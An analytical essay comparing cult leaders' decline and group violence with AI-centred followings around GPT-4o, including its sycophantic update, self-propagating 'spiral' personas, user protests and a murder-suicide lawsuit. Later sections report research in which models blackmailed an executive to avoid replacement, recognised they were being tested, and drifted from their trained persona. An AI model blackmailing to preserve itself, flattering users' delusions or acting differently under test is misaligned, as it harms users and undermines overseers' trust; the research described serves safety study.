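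A Nebraska court considered this diagnosis in the case of Dennis Ryan, whose father, Michael, claimed that God spoke to him and led an armed religious group on a farm near the town of Rulo. In 1985 Michael and Dennis, who was fifteen, tortured and killed a member named James Thimm. At Dennis's trial, one defence expert diagnosed a dependent personality disorder, another described "shared paranoia", and a third diagnosed shared psychotic disorder. A psychiatrist for the prosecution found no mental illness, and even the expert who diagnosed shared psychotic disorder thought Dennis had known the killing was illegal. The jury convicted him of second-degree murder, and after a successful appeal he pleaded guilty to manslaughter.

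Ronald Luff's case is probably closer to that of most followers who kill, because it shows that a sane person can act on a leader's delusion out of trust in the leader. Luff belonged to a group in Kirtland, Ohio, whose leader, Jeffrey Lundgren, claimed that God had commanded him to kill a family of five. In April 1989 Luff led the family to the pit where the others killed them. A psychiatrist who testified for Luff found no mental illness in him, but believed he had not recognized the killings as morally wrong.

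Ordinary trust is enough to explain much of what happened at Jonestown. Jones read out the news himself, and some of the threats he described were real. People who hear only one side of a story and sometimes see part of it confirmed can reach their leader's conclusions without sharing his illness.

Over the two and a half years after the leaders' deaths, more Solar Temple members died together, which also counts against a medical explanation. If members had simply caught Di Mambro's delusion, it should have weakened once he was gone. The survivors still had one another, and their agreement probably did more to sustain the belief than his memory did.

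Followers can die because of a leader's fears without sharing them. About thirty of the Solar Temple's dead in Switzerland went to a ritual not knowing they would be shot. Only the small group that killed them had to be convinced.

### Delusions, anger and individual violence

If a leader's paranoia makes violence more likely, people who believe that others are plotting against them should be more violent than other people. Psychiatric researchers have tested this in patients, with mixed results.

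*Violence and Delusions* (Appelbaum and colleagues, 2000) used data from the MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study, which followed 1,136 patients after they left psychiatric hospitals at three sites in the United States. Researchers interviewed the patients about every ten weeks for a year about their symptoms and any violence. Patients who were delusional at one interview were no more likely than other patients to be violent in the following weeks. Patients who were generally suspicious, even without delusions, were more likely to be violent later.

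Simone Ullrich, Robert Keers and Jeremy Coid (2014) reanalysed the same data in *Delusions, Anger, and Serious Violence*. They argued that delusions come and go, so a delusion in March may be a poor predictor of a fight in May. When they compared delusions and serious violence within the same period, they found that several delusions were associated with violence, including beliefs about being spied on and plotted against, and that anger accounted for the connection. However, measuring both in the same period makes it harder to establish which came first.

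Coid and colleagues (2013), in *The Relationship Between Delusions and Violence*, interviewed 458 people in East London who were having a first episode of psychosis. In the previous twelve months, 38 per cent had been violent, and 12 per cent seriously so. Anger was the only emotion caused by the patients' delusions that was associated with more violence. Delusions of persecution, of being spied on and of conspiracy were linked to serious violence through anger.

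These studies cover patients who attacked someone themselves. None was a prophet with followers, and a leader who orders others to be violent may not resemble these patients at all. Still, the studies suggest that a paranoid leader's anger deserves more attention than the strangeness of his beliefs. On a tape from the spring of 1994, Di Mambro rages at traitors, and that autumn he had a family stabbed to death. Applewhite's beliefs were at least as strange, but his recorded plans show no comparable anger, and his group killed only its own willing members. Koresh's letter of 9 April 1993 alarmed the FBI's consultants because it was angrier than his videotape from a month earlier. Two or three cases cannot establish a pattern, and anger at traitors is easier to find in a leader when we already know his group killed some.

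### Gambling for resurrection

Legal jeopardy can lead even a healthy, clear-thinking leader to violence, because his interests may differ from his followers'. Political scientists have worked out this logic for wars. In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994), George Downs and David Rocke formally analyzed the problem that citizens face when a head of state knows much more than they do about a foreign intervention. A leader who will lose office if a war ends badly may prolong it against the odds, because only an unlikely victory can keep him in office.

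An invented example shows how this works. Surrender costs the leader 10. Fighting has a 10 per cent chance of costing him nothing, and he can lose no more than 10 if it fails, because he has only one career, or one life, to lose. On average he expects to lose 9 by fighting, which is better than 10, so he fights. His followers would lose 20 by surrendering but 100 in a failed fight:

| Outcome | Chance | Leader loses | Followers lose |
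|---|---|---|---|
| Surrender | Certain | 10 | 20 |
| Fight and succeed | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Fight and fail | 90% | 10 | 100 |
| Average result of fighting | | 9 | 90 |

The followers expect to lose 90 by fighting, more than four times what surrender would cost them, and the leader still chooses to fight.

More generally, if the leader would lose *S* by surrendering, can lose at most *L*, and has a chance of success *p*, he does better to fight whenever (1 − *p*) × *L* is less than *S*. When *S* and *L* are equal, any chance of success makes fighting the better choice. If a prosecutor offered terms that reduced his loss from surrendering to 5, he would fight only if he thought his chance of success was better than half.

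Hein Goemans applied similar reasoning to the First World War in *War and Punishment* (2000), arguing that some leaders fight on because they expect severe punishment whether they lose a little or a lot. *Peace at What Price?* (2015) finds that voters and rivals are more likely to punish leaders for failing to win a war if those leaders were responsible for taking their country into it. Prorok (2013) extends the argument to civil wars, including the idea that leaders whom both their own side and their opponents blame for the war have the most reason to prolong a losing one. Downs and Rocke's version of the argument depends on the leader knowing things that citizens do not, but later versions show that he may gamble even when everyone knows the odds.

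This research covers governments and the parties to civil wars. Applying its reasoning to religious groups is an inference, although rebel leaders, who hold no legal office and may face execution, are fairly similar to Asahara.

Asahara fits the model well. By March 1995 he was responsible for enough murders to face a death sentence, so another attack could hardly increase his own punishment, and it might have stopped the raid. The attack harmed his followers much more. Police arrested many of them, thousands of ordinary members lost the movement they had given their homes and savings to, and in July 2018 the government executed him and twelve of his disciples.

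Koresh fits less well. After four agents had died, he had little to gain from surrender, and delay left open the possibility of better terms or divine intervention. But he also let thirty-five people go during the siege, and a leader who saw his followers only as protection would have had less reason to do that.

The model does not explain a mass suicide. A gamble needs some chance of winning, and Jones, who died with his followers, had none when he ordered them to drink poison, unless he counted survival in history or heaven as a win. The attack on Ryan's party a few hours earlier looks more like a gamble, because it might have silenced the witnesses. But it was a very poor one, since the congressman's disappearance would have brought many investigators.

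Other forms of decline can change the calculation. Paranoia makes surrender look worse than it is. Jones told residents that mercenaries would torture them if they were taken alive, and if he believed it, he greatly overestimated *S*. Drugs might lead a man to overestimate *p*. A fatal illness makes less difference than one might expect, because a dying man loses little from either a long prison sentence or death in a fight. His own safety matters less to the choice, and his beliefs about the afterlife or his reputation matter more.

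### Outside opposition or the leader's mind?

Scholars disagree about how much these links matter compared with pressure from outside. John Hall, Philip Schuyler and Sylvaine Trinh, in *Apocalypse Observed* (2000), accept that apocalyptic beliefs, a charismatic leader and isolation can make a group prone to violence, but argue that the violence comes from conflict with a coalition of opponents, officials and journalists. According to the summary in *New Religious Movements and Violence*, they describe two endings. The conflict may escalate into something like war, or the group may escape its opponents through collective suicide, which it understands as a passage to another world.

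David Bromley's model, published in 2002, divides conflicts between a group and its opponents into stages. At each stage both sides can fight on, compromise or back down, so most conflicts end early. In the last stage each side regards the other as dangerous, mediators drop out, and one side tries to end the conflict for good, by dying together or by battle. Either side can do this. On this view, a leader's decline would matter mainly because it makes him worse at compromise.

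Walliss accepts the opposition argument only for Waco and prefers Wessinger's idea of a fragile millennial group. In Wessinger's account, every religious group has an ultimate concern that matters more to its members than anything else, and a group becomes fragile when internal problems and outside opposition together threaten that concern. Its members may then kill to protect their goal or die to reach it. Walliss thinks the idea needs modifying for Heaven's Gate and the Ugandan movement, where internal problems alone seem to have been enough.

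Much of this dispute is about whether imagined opposition counts. Dawson notes that the Solar Temple, Aum and Heaven's Gate faced little effective opposition, but that leaders and many members wrongly believed that they were being persecuted and had little time left. A theory of outside opposition that includes imagined persecution can fit almost any case, and it still leaves open why the group believed it was persecuted. The leader's state of mind is one obvious possible explanation. Members' real experiences are another, since Heaven's Gate did meet ridicule and Aum did have critics, and a group can exaggerate such experiences without a paranoid leader.

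In *Cults: Faith, Healing, and Coercion* (1999), the psychiatrist Marc Galanter finds four conditions common to Peoples Temple, the Branch Davidians, Aum and Heaven's Gate: isolation, a grandiose and paranoid leader, absolute control over members, and government mismanagement. A leader who needs absolute control fears that someone will take it from him, and creates a siege mentality to keep members loyal. Galanter uses "mismanagement" to mean that officials failed to stop illegal activity early, whereas Hall and his co-authors worry about officials who do too much.

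J. Gordon Melton and Bromley, who worked together on a 2002 collection about religious violence, both doubted that scholars can trace an organization's actions to one person's personality. They had a point, since new religious groups rarely kill. *New Religious Movements and Violence* reports that the United States has over two thousand religious groups, half of them founded since 1960, and that fewer than two dozen groups have been involved in homicides or suicides with multiple deaths since the 1970s.

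Stephen Kent, a Canadian sociologist, replied in 2004 with a list of leaders whose disorders or drug use he connected to violence. He argued that founders turn their own problems into doctrine, which makes their groups quicker to see enemies and less able to compromise. He drew on research into family violence and on a model by Kenneth Roy, in which people who cannot resolve their anger hold on to it and later events can bring it out. His best evidence about Jones is a report by the journalist Tim Reiterman that a psychiatric examination some years before Jonestown found Jones "paranoid with delusions of grandeur". An examination is stronger evidence than a diagnosis from books, but this one also dates the paranoia to a period when the Temple was still growing.

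Kent and his opponents were partly arguing about different things. Melton and Bromley counted multiple homicides and suicides, and found about twenty groups. Kent counted any use of force that causes harm, including beatings, sexual assault and medical neglect, and considered the number of violent groups beyond counting. A leader's personality can easily explain why he beats or abuses the people around him, since he can do that without much help. It explains mass death less well, because he needs their cooperation for that. Kent also chose leaders whose groups had been violent, so his list has the same flaw as the list of famous cases. He called his model partial, and wrote that exaggerating the leader's role would be alarmist and ignoring it unwise.

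A leader whose mind changed suddenly would be a better test than one who was always difficult. New Vrindaban, a Hare Krishna commune in West Virginia, comes close to such a case. In 1985 a devotee beat its leader, Kirtanananda, on the head so badly that his mental state changed, and drug dealing, racketeering and sexual abuse at the commune then increased. But a follower had already committed one of the commune's murders in 1983, so the injury may have only made an already violent group worse.

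Dawson (2006) criticized psychological explanations of this kind of violence in *Psychopathologies and the attribution of charisma*, and had made a similar objection in 2002. If followers attribute charisma to a leader, as the 2006 title implies, a diagnosis of the leader alone leaves out the followers' role.

By 2009 Dawson had moved some way towards explaining the violence by causes inside the group. He had previously favoured Hall and Bromley's interactive view, but thinking about home-grown terrorists made him take more seriously the argument that apocalyptic belief and charismatic authority can be enough on their own. He admitted that scholars of new religions had resisted this argument because it might sound like blaming everything on cults and their leaders. He tells students to picture a stick of dynamite. The ingredients are apocalyptic belief, intense attachment to a leader and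 isolation. Each is harmless alone, and something still has to light the fuse. The leader's health and sanity are not among these ingredients, so a leader's decline would be one of the many things that can light the fuse, most of which he thinks come from outside the group.

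## GPT-4o and its followers, 2025–2026

Since 2025, researchers have also described AI-centred followings, whose members treat a chatbot, or a persona it plays, as a guide or an object of devotion. The best documented formed around GPT-4o, a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce replies). OpenAI released it in May 2024, and it was the default model in the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, until August 2025.

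A model cannot fall ill or face arrest, but the company that runs it can change its behaviour or withdraw it, and OpenAI did both. These events are the nearest equivalent to a leader's decline, so they can be set beside the dates of any harm:

| Date | What happened to GPT-4o | What users did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March 2025 | OpenAI updates the model | Reports of "awakened" personas surge in early April |
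| 24–28 April 2025 | OpenAI releases a flattering version and withdraws it | Persona posts keep increasing until the summer |
| 3 August 2025 | No known change | A user in Greenwich, Connecticut, kills his mother and himself |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI removes the model, then restores it within days | Grief, petitions and a hashtag campaign |
| September 2025 | OpenAI confirms that it switches sensitive chats to other models | More protest |
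| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires the model from ChatGPT | Protest posts peak; some users build replacements |

### The update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was too sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter or agree with users at the cost of accuracy. The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called its responses "overly supportive but disingenuous". A fuller account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), admitted that the version had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The anger matters because the studies of psychotic patients described earlier linked delusions to violence mainly through anger.

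OpenAI attributed the fault to its training process. It shows a model many examples of good answers, then scores the model's own answers with several "reward signals" and trains it to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked useful separately, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations also made the effect worse.

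A few expert testers warned OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and people in a small trial liked the new version. No test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version and later called this the wrong decision. It changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about twenty-four hours.

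The faulty version was in use for less than a week, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Withdrawing it did not necessarily end the problem, because the version OpenAI restored may also have been sycophantic. OpenAI said its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

### Spiral personas

Some followers of GPT-4o believed that they had awakened a consciousness in the chatbot. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) manually reviewed hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and found many users whose chatbots claimed to be conscious. These chatbots, which Lopez calls spiral personas, gave themselves names and wrote at length about spirals, recursion and a "flame" of self-awareness. They look like a case of persona drift, in which a model moves away from its trained character over a conversation or after further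 training.

Typically, a user reported in the spring of 2025 that an entity had emerged in ChatGPT, then introduced it on Reddit, usually with a manifesto the model had written. The two signed posts together as a "dyad", and the user stopped posting about earlier interests. Some users published "seeds", short prompts meant to produce similar personas in other people's chatbots, or "spores", files describing one persona in enough detail to recreate it elsewhere. Others campaigned for AI rights or set up online communities for what they called Spiralism.

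Lopez found almost nothing of this kind before January 2025, a little over the next three months, and a sudden increase at the start of April. Lopez attributes the increase to the update of 27 March. The April sycophancy update cannot have caused it, because that came more than three weeks later. Another possible cause is a feature launched on 10 April that let ChatGPT refer to past chats, but it also came slightly too late, unless OpenAI had already been testing it widely.

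Nobody has measured how common spiral personas are. Even if Lopez had confirmed two thousand cases, they would be 0.0004 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, and that would be a minimum, since most people do not post their conversations. Lopez lists drug use (psychedelics and heavy cannabis), mental illness or neurodivergence, brain injury and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors. But Lopez had no comparison group of ordinary ChatGPT users, so the list may partly reflect who writes about such experiences on Reddit.

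Lopez's March 2026 update, CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, reports that roughly 30 per cent of cases led to a project such as spreading seeds or founding a community. It also reports that about half of the accounts Lopez was tracking stopped posting about spirals after OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025. This drop is consistent with the model having sustained the behaviour, but interest might have faded anyway, and OpenAI brought the model back for paying users within days.

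Users moved the personas to Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and about half of the seeds that Lopez tried on GPT-5 produced something similar. Nearly every case seemed to start in ChatGPT. The exception was a man who had apparently used only DeepSeek.

### Parasites or causes?

Lopez compared the personas to parasites because many encouraged false beliefs in their users and spread to other people through them. Psychosis was uncommon, and some relationships seemed harmless or even helpful, but Lopez thought most did harm.

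A commenter on the article objected that this leaves out what the users believed. Someone who thinks a conscious being is trapped in a chatbot has a good reason to post its messages, and may see the work as humanitarian aid. The commenter argued that describing these users as infected hosts is like describing Christianity as a text that makes people build churches without mentioning that Christians think it is true. Another commenter thought the comparison with a self-copying text was useful because it works whether or not the claims are true. *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, tried to work out what predictions follow from the parasite idea.

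Lopez replied that altruism was only part of the motive, because the chatbots had also convinced users that they were special for being present at the start of a new era. This sounds much like the appeal of the human leaders discussed earlier. If the commenter is right about the users' beliefs, the dangerous moment should come when the company threatens to delete the model, because believers would see deletion as killing someone.

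At least one set of messages ruled out violence. Two users had been pasting their chatbots' output back and forth on Reddit when the messages switched to base64, a common text encoding that people cannot read at a glance. Lopez decoded them and found a doctrine of "engaged nonviolence" that banned lethal force. Attempts to erase "memory" were among the events that called for a response, but the strongest response allowed was to cut off contact. Dawson found that violent groups had usually changed their doctrine to allow killing or death before anyone died, whereas this doctrine forbids killing. However, this is one conversation, and the users may not have known what the encoded messages contained.

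### Removal and return in August 2025

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Protests began within hours. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts from the following week. In about 27 per cent, the writers expressed attachment to the model as a friend, partner or source of comfort, and in about 13 per cent they said they relied on it for work. One user mourned a persona named Hugh and wished they had been able to say goodbye. Another said that "without the 4o, he's not Rui".

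The reaction extended beyond English speakers. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compared Japanese and English comments, quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and asked for the option to use the earlier model again.

The campaign used ordinary means, and it worked. OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days. Lopez also cites an OpenAI employee who posts as roon. According to roon, GPT-4o had clearly written many of the private messages asking for its return, meaning that users had asked the model to argue for itself or at least let it draft their messages.

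Lai tested whether losing the choice of model turned personal grief into a political demand. Of the 31 posts that used strongly coercive words such as "forced", 52 per cent also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15 per cent of posts that mentioned no loss of choice or only hinted at it. Talk of friendship and loss did not follow this pattern. Lai treats the result as suggestive because so few posts used coercive words, but it gives some reason to think that the people who felt most coerced turned to arguments about fair treatment.

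The posts came from only 381 accounts, and the grief in them may be exaggerated because people perform for an audience on social media. Lai found few users who discussed moving their companion to another company's service, whereas Lopez describes such moves as common. The difference may come from where they looked, since users who had successfully moved their companion had less reason to join a campaign to save GPT-4o.

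### Retirement in February 2026

The dispute continued after the model came back. In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, regardless of which model the user had selected. In November, roon, an OpenAI employee, called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and expressed hope that it would die soon, which gave the people who loved the model a named opponent inside the company.

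On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That would be about 190,000 people, based on the 190 million daily users Lopez cited for 2025. The figure probably understates how many wanted the model, since, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), the company had restored it only for paying subscribers.

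*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) examines 61,846 original #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting rose quickly after the announcement, peaked around the retirement and then gradually declined. Wu used GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model, to sort the posts by subject and by reason. About 11 per cent of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about collective action (petitions, community activity and publicity). Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship and 29 per cent mentioned users' rights.

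*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the campaign as grief caused by attachment, rather than a rational judgement that the new models were worse. Wu's figures suggest this is too simple, because 28 per cent of the posts that gave reasons said no other model was an adequate replacement. The two motives are hard to separate, since a person attached to GPT-4o would probably find any replacement inadequate.

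Three days before the retirement, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were trying to keep a version of the model. They could attempt this because OpenAI still let software developers use GPT-4o through its programming interface. According to Wu, on 17 February the company stopped offering developers the version that ChatGPT had used, leaving an older one from November 2024. Businesses and schools could also keep GPT-4o in their customized chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

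The ending was gradual, and GPT-4o's users had two weeks' notice. They could try to rebuild their companion, although some would not have accepted the copy as the same being. Applewhite's students, by contrast, had believed that no other guide would come for two thousand years.

### The killing in Greenwich

According to the police account in Fortune (2025), Stein-Erik Soelberg, a fifty-six-year-old former technology worker, beat and strangled his mother, Suzanne Adams, and killed himself at their home in Greenwich in early August 2025. The medical examiner ruled the deaths a homicide and a suicide. Adams died on 3 August, according to a complaint cited in LexisNexis' *ChatGPT blamed for US murder-suicide in lawsuit*.

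ChatGPT's role is so far only alleged. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft on 11 December 2025, and Soelberg's own estate sued OpenAI on 29 December. Legal Newsline's *Murderer's estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime* summarizes the second complaint. Soelberg believed that people were spying on him and trying to kill him. The complaint quotes replies in which ChatGPT told him he was not crazy, called his vigilance "fully justified" and supported his belief that an elite was planning a fake alien invasion.

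In July, the complaint says, Soelberg's conversations turned to his mother. He had switched off her printer because it blinked when he walked past, and she was annoyed. ChatGPT described the printer as a surveillance device. Soelberg also came to believe that she and a friend had tried to poison him through the air vents of his car.

The quoted replies, if genuine, are good evidence because Soelberg had posted some of his exchanges online before anyone died. But lawyers chose the quotations to support a claim for damages, and when the second suit was filed, the lawyers were still seeking the conversations from the last days. Without those conversations, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the chatbot encouraged him, argued with him or was not involved when he decided to kill.

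Soelberg had been in trouble long before he used GPT-4o. His estate's complaint traces his mental decline to a 2018 divorce and mentions years of struggling with alcohol. Greenwich Free Press' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Intensified Old Greenwich Man's Delusions* reports that police arrested him more than once after he moved in with his mother. His estate accepts that he was "more than ready to believe" the chatbot. If the suits are right, ChatGPT worsened a decline that had already begun.

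This case differs from those of the human leaders because the follower was the one who was ill. The complaint describes Soelberg bringing his suspicions to a program that agreed with them, much as disciples agreed with Asahara. One quoted reply credited Soelberg with giving the chatbot a soul, which is close to the awakenings Lopez describes. Nothing in the reported complaints suggests that Soelberg belonged to a community of GPT-4o users or that anyone else helped him.

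### What the courts have decided

The courts have made procedural decisions about the case but have not ruled on whether ChatGPT helped cause the deaths. In February 2026, California Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped the Adams suit with other claims against OpenAI so one court could manage them. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports twelve cases. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or told users how to harm themselves.

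In April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to pause the Soelberg estate's suit while the state court dealt with the others. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing of Adams, and the federal case is about whether it contributed to her son's suicide. Seeborg had "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle the federal one.

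Other suits allege danger to someone besides the user. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a claim that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then produced a "personalized plan" for murdering him. In another case, an anonymous woman said that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that OpenAI suspended his account on 8 April 2026, a day before she sued, and that a judge ordered the company to keep it blocked and hand over his chat logs. Both cases concern one person acting alone.

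### Did the change come first, and did followers act together?

GPT-4o's older, more general sycophancy is a better candidate for the trigger of the Greenwich killing than the faulty April update or the model's removal. GPT-4o was the default model in the months before the killing, so Soelberg was probably using it, and the alleged replies resemble the behaviour that OpenAI had admitted to in April. The April update is an unlikely trigger because OpenAI had withdrawn it more than three months before the killing, and the removal cannot have been the trigger because it came four days after. But most of the replies quoted in press reports are undated, so it is impossible to say whether a particular update changed the replies he received.

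GPT-4o's removal in August 2025 and its retirement in February 2026 are better tests of whether followers become violent when they lose the object of their devotion. Both times, followers acted together by posting, petitioning and writing to OpenAI's staff. None of Lai, Wu or Lopez reports that followers attacked anyone or died together, and no such case appears in the lawsuits described above, including those from 2026.

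This is weak evidence that no group violence occurred. Wu sorted posts into eight subjects, none of them threats, left out replies, and could not see deleted posts or private messages. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that users sent death threats to OpenAI employees in the model's own words. It credits Lopez with establishing the record of these events, but neither of Lopez's articles mentions death threats, so the claim needs better evidence. Some users had called GPT-4o a lifeline, and a study of hashtags would not show whether any of them harmed themselves after losing it.

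The following was also much less of a group than Peoples Temple or Aum. Its members mostly lived apart and could log off, and each had a different AI persona. Lopez was unsure how much ideology they shared. One user described something closer to the older pattern in a comment to Lopez's readers, quoted in the 2026 article. People on a ChatGPT forum had bullied this user, who now kept away from others and talked almost only to the AI.

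Many left without much difficulty. One user believed for six months that ChatGPT might be conscious, until Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model from another company, challenged the idea. When the user went back and asked ChatGPT whether any of it had been real, it replied that it had only been trying to please. Lopez suspects that this answer was also sycophantic, because by then the user wanted to hear a denial.

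## Which triggers an AI lacks and which it could reproduce

A language model cannot run a fever, depend on sedatives or go to prison, but a leader's decline can also lead to violence through what followers believe about it. Applewhite had no cancer, yet his followers prepared to die because they believed that their only guide was leaving. Whether a trigger could reappear around an AI therefore depends on what connects the leader's condition to the followers' actions.

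| Form of decline | What a model lacks | Possible stand-in | What researchers have observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | A body and a lifespan | Retirement by its maker | Protest by users; blackmail by older models in staged tests |
| Drug dependence | A brain that drugs can alter | Retraining, or drift in a long conversation | Changed behaviour in several models |
| Legal jeopardy | Liberty, money or a career to lose | A lawsuit or court order against its maker | Lawsuits, but no known effect on followers |
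| Paranoia | Possibly nothing that matters | Text that accuses others of plots | False accusations by older models in a simulation |

The middle two columns contain arguments that nobody can check against a case, because no group of followers centred on an AI is known to have killed or died together.

### Retirement as a deadline

A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which its maker sets during training. Weights do not wear out, so a model can be as capable on its last day of service as on its first. Its users may never see a decline like that of Jones, who staggered in front of his followers.

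Retiring an AI model sets a deadline, as Applewhite's supposed cancer did. But that deadline could make death seem urgent only to followers who believed, as his students did, that nobody else could guide them. Some GPT-4o users wrote that nothing could replace it, yet they responded to its retirement by petitioning and making copies of it.

An AI may be able to reproduce a false belief about its retirement more easily than the real event. Models write text that fits the conversation, so a persona could tell a user that its maker is about to erase it when no such plan exists. The user could check the company's announcements, but a devoted one might trust the persona over them. How often personas make such claims is unknown, because Lai and Wu studied what users posted, not what the chatbots had told them.

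### What models do when they face replacement

Lynch and colleagues designed a test in 2025 that resembles the situation of a leader who learns he has little time left. The model acts as Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It reads emails revealing that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Researchers record whether it threatens to expose him. According to *Teaching Claude why*, a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Claude Opus 4 made this threat in up to 96 per cent of runs.

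Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic later looked for signals that accompany this behaviour inside another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This gave them a direction in the space of activations for each emotion, such as "desperate" or "calm". Adding more of a direction while the model runs, called steering, makes it behave more like a person with that emotion. The researchers stress that this does not show that the model feels anything.

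Anthropic's summary of the work, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail 22 per cent of the time across a set of similar scenarios. The "desperate" signal rose sharply as the model wrote about how few minutes it had left, then fell once it went back to ordinary emails. Steering the model towards "desperate" made blackmail more common, and steering it towards "calm" made it less common. Moderate anger also raised the rate, but with strong anger the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a case study on the forum LessWrong, found a similar effect in Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model that chose blackmail in about two-thirds of runs when it faced shutdown.

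A leader's fear can last longer than a signal that comes and goes within one conversation. Jones dreaded arrest for more than a year. Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence that Sonnet 4.5 keeps an emotional state persistently active, although the model can refer back to everything earlier in the same conversation.

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test, meaning no blackmail at all, and credits changes to its safety training. But Haiku 4.5 often wrote that it suspected it was being tested, according to Anthropic's safety-test report on the model, as quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models. It did so in all three kinds of scenario that Anthropic used, which involved blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to show what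 Haiku 4.5 would do in a real emergency. The perfect scores may reflect better training, models that recognize the test, or both.

Suspecting a test does not make a model paranoid, because the suspicion was correct, as Koresh's expectation of armed agents was.

Even the older results show nothing close to a leader's order to his followers. The model in these tests had an email account and a secret but no followers, and the researchers did not test whether it would urge loyal users to harm someone. The closest real event is probably GPT-4o helping to draft messages that asked for its own return, apparently at users' request.

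### Retraining as the equivalent of a drug

A drug can change a leader's behaviour while his followers still see the same man. Retraining can similarly change a model's behaviour while users still see the same name and chat window. The best-known example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users.

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that after they trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code, it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the damage as broad but much worse on some questions than on others. None of the several training schedules they tried taught the narrow task equally well with clearly less damage elsewhere. They could also partly predict which questions the model would answer badly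 from its activations before the narrow training. The training may therefore bring out tendencies that were already there, much as Jones seems to have been suspicious of people before he used drugs heavily.

Developers can look for such changes using persona vectors, introduced by Chen and colleagues (2025). These work much like the emotion directions described above. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait, such as sycophancy. Researchers collect the model's activations when it shows the trait and when it does not, and subtract one average from the other. They can then measure how far a model moves in that direction after new training, or steer it back. Nobody could test Jones's blood without his consent, but a company can run this check on its own model at any time, although the check covers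 only traits that someone thought to describe.

A company also retrains a model deliberately and can restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did. Drug dependence is harder to reverse, and Jones had a strong motive to hide his dependence.

### Drift in long conversations

A model's behaviour can also change without retraining. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied persona drift in three models with public weights: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 characters, generated 1,200 answers per character, and averaged the activations for each character. The characters differed most along a single line. Consultants and reviewers were at one end, close to the Assistant, the helpful character companies train their models to play. Ghosts and bards were at the other, along with prophets in Gemma's case.

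The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average for all the fully played characters. A model's position on this axis shows how close it is to its trained character. When the researchers steered Llama and Gemma far from the Assistant end, both models began writing mystical, theatrical prose that sounds a lot like the spiral personas.

Three other AI systems then played users in conversations of up to fifteen turns on four subjects. Qwen and GPT-5, for example, held 100 conversations on each subject. All three models being studied stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing help, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. This happened whichever system played the user.

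Drift made harmful answers moderately more likely. The correlation between a model's position on the axis after one message and its rate of harmful answers to the next was between 0.39 and 0.52. The character also mattered, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers.

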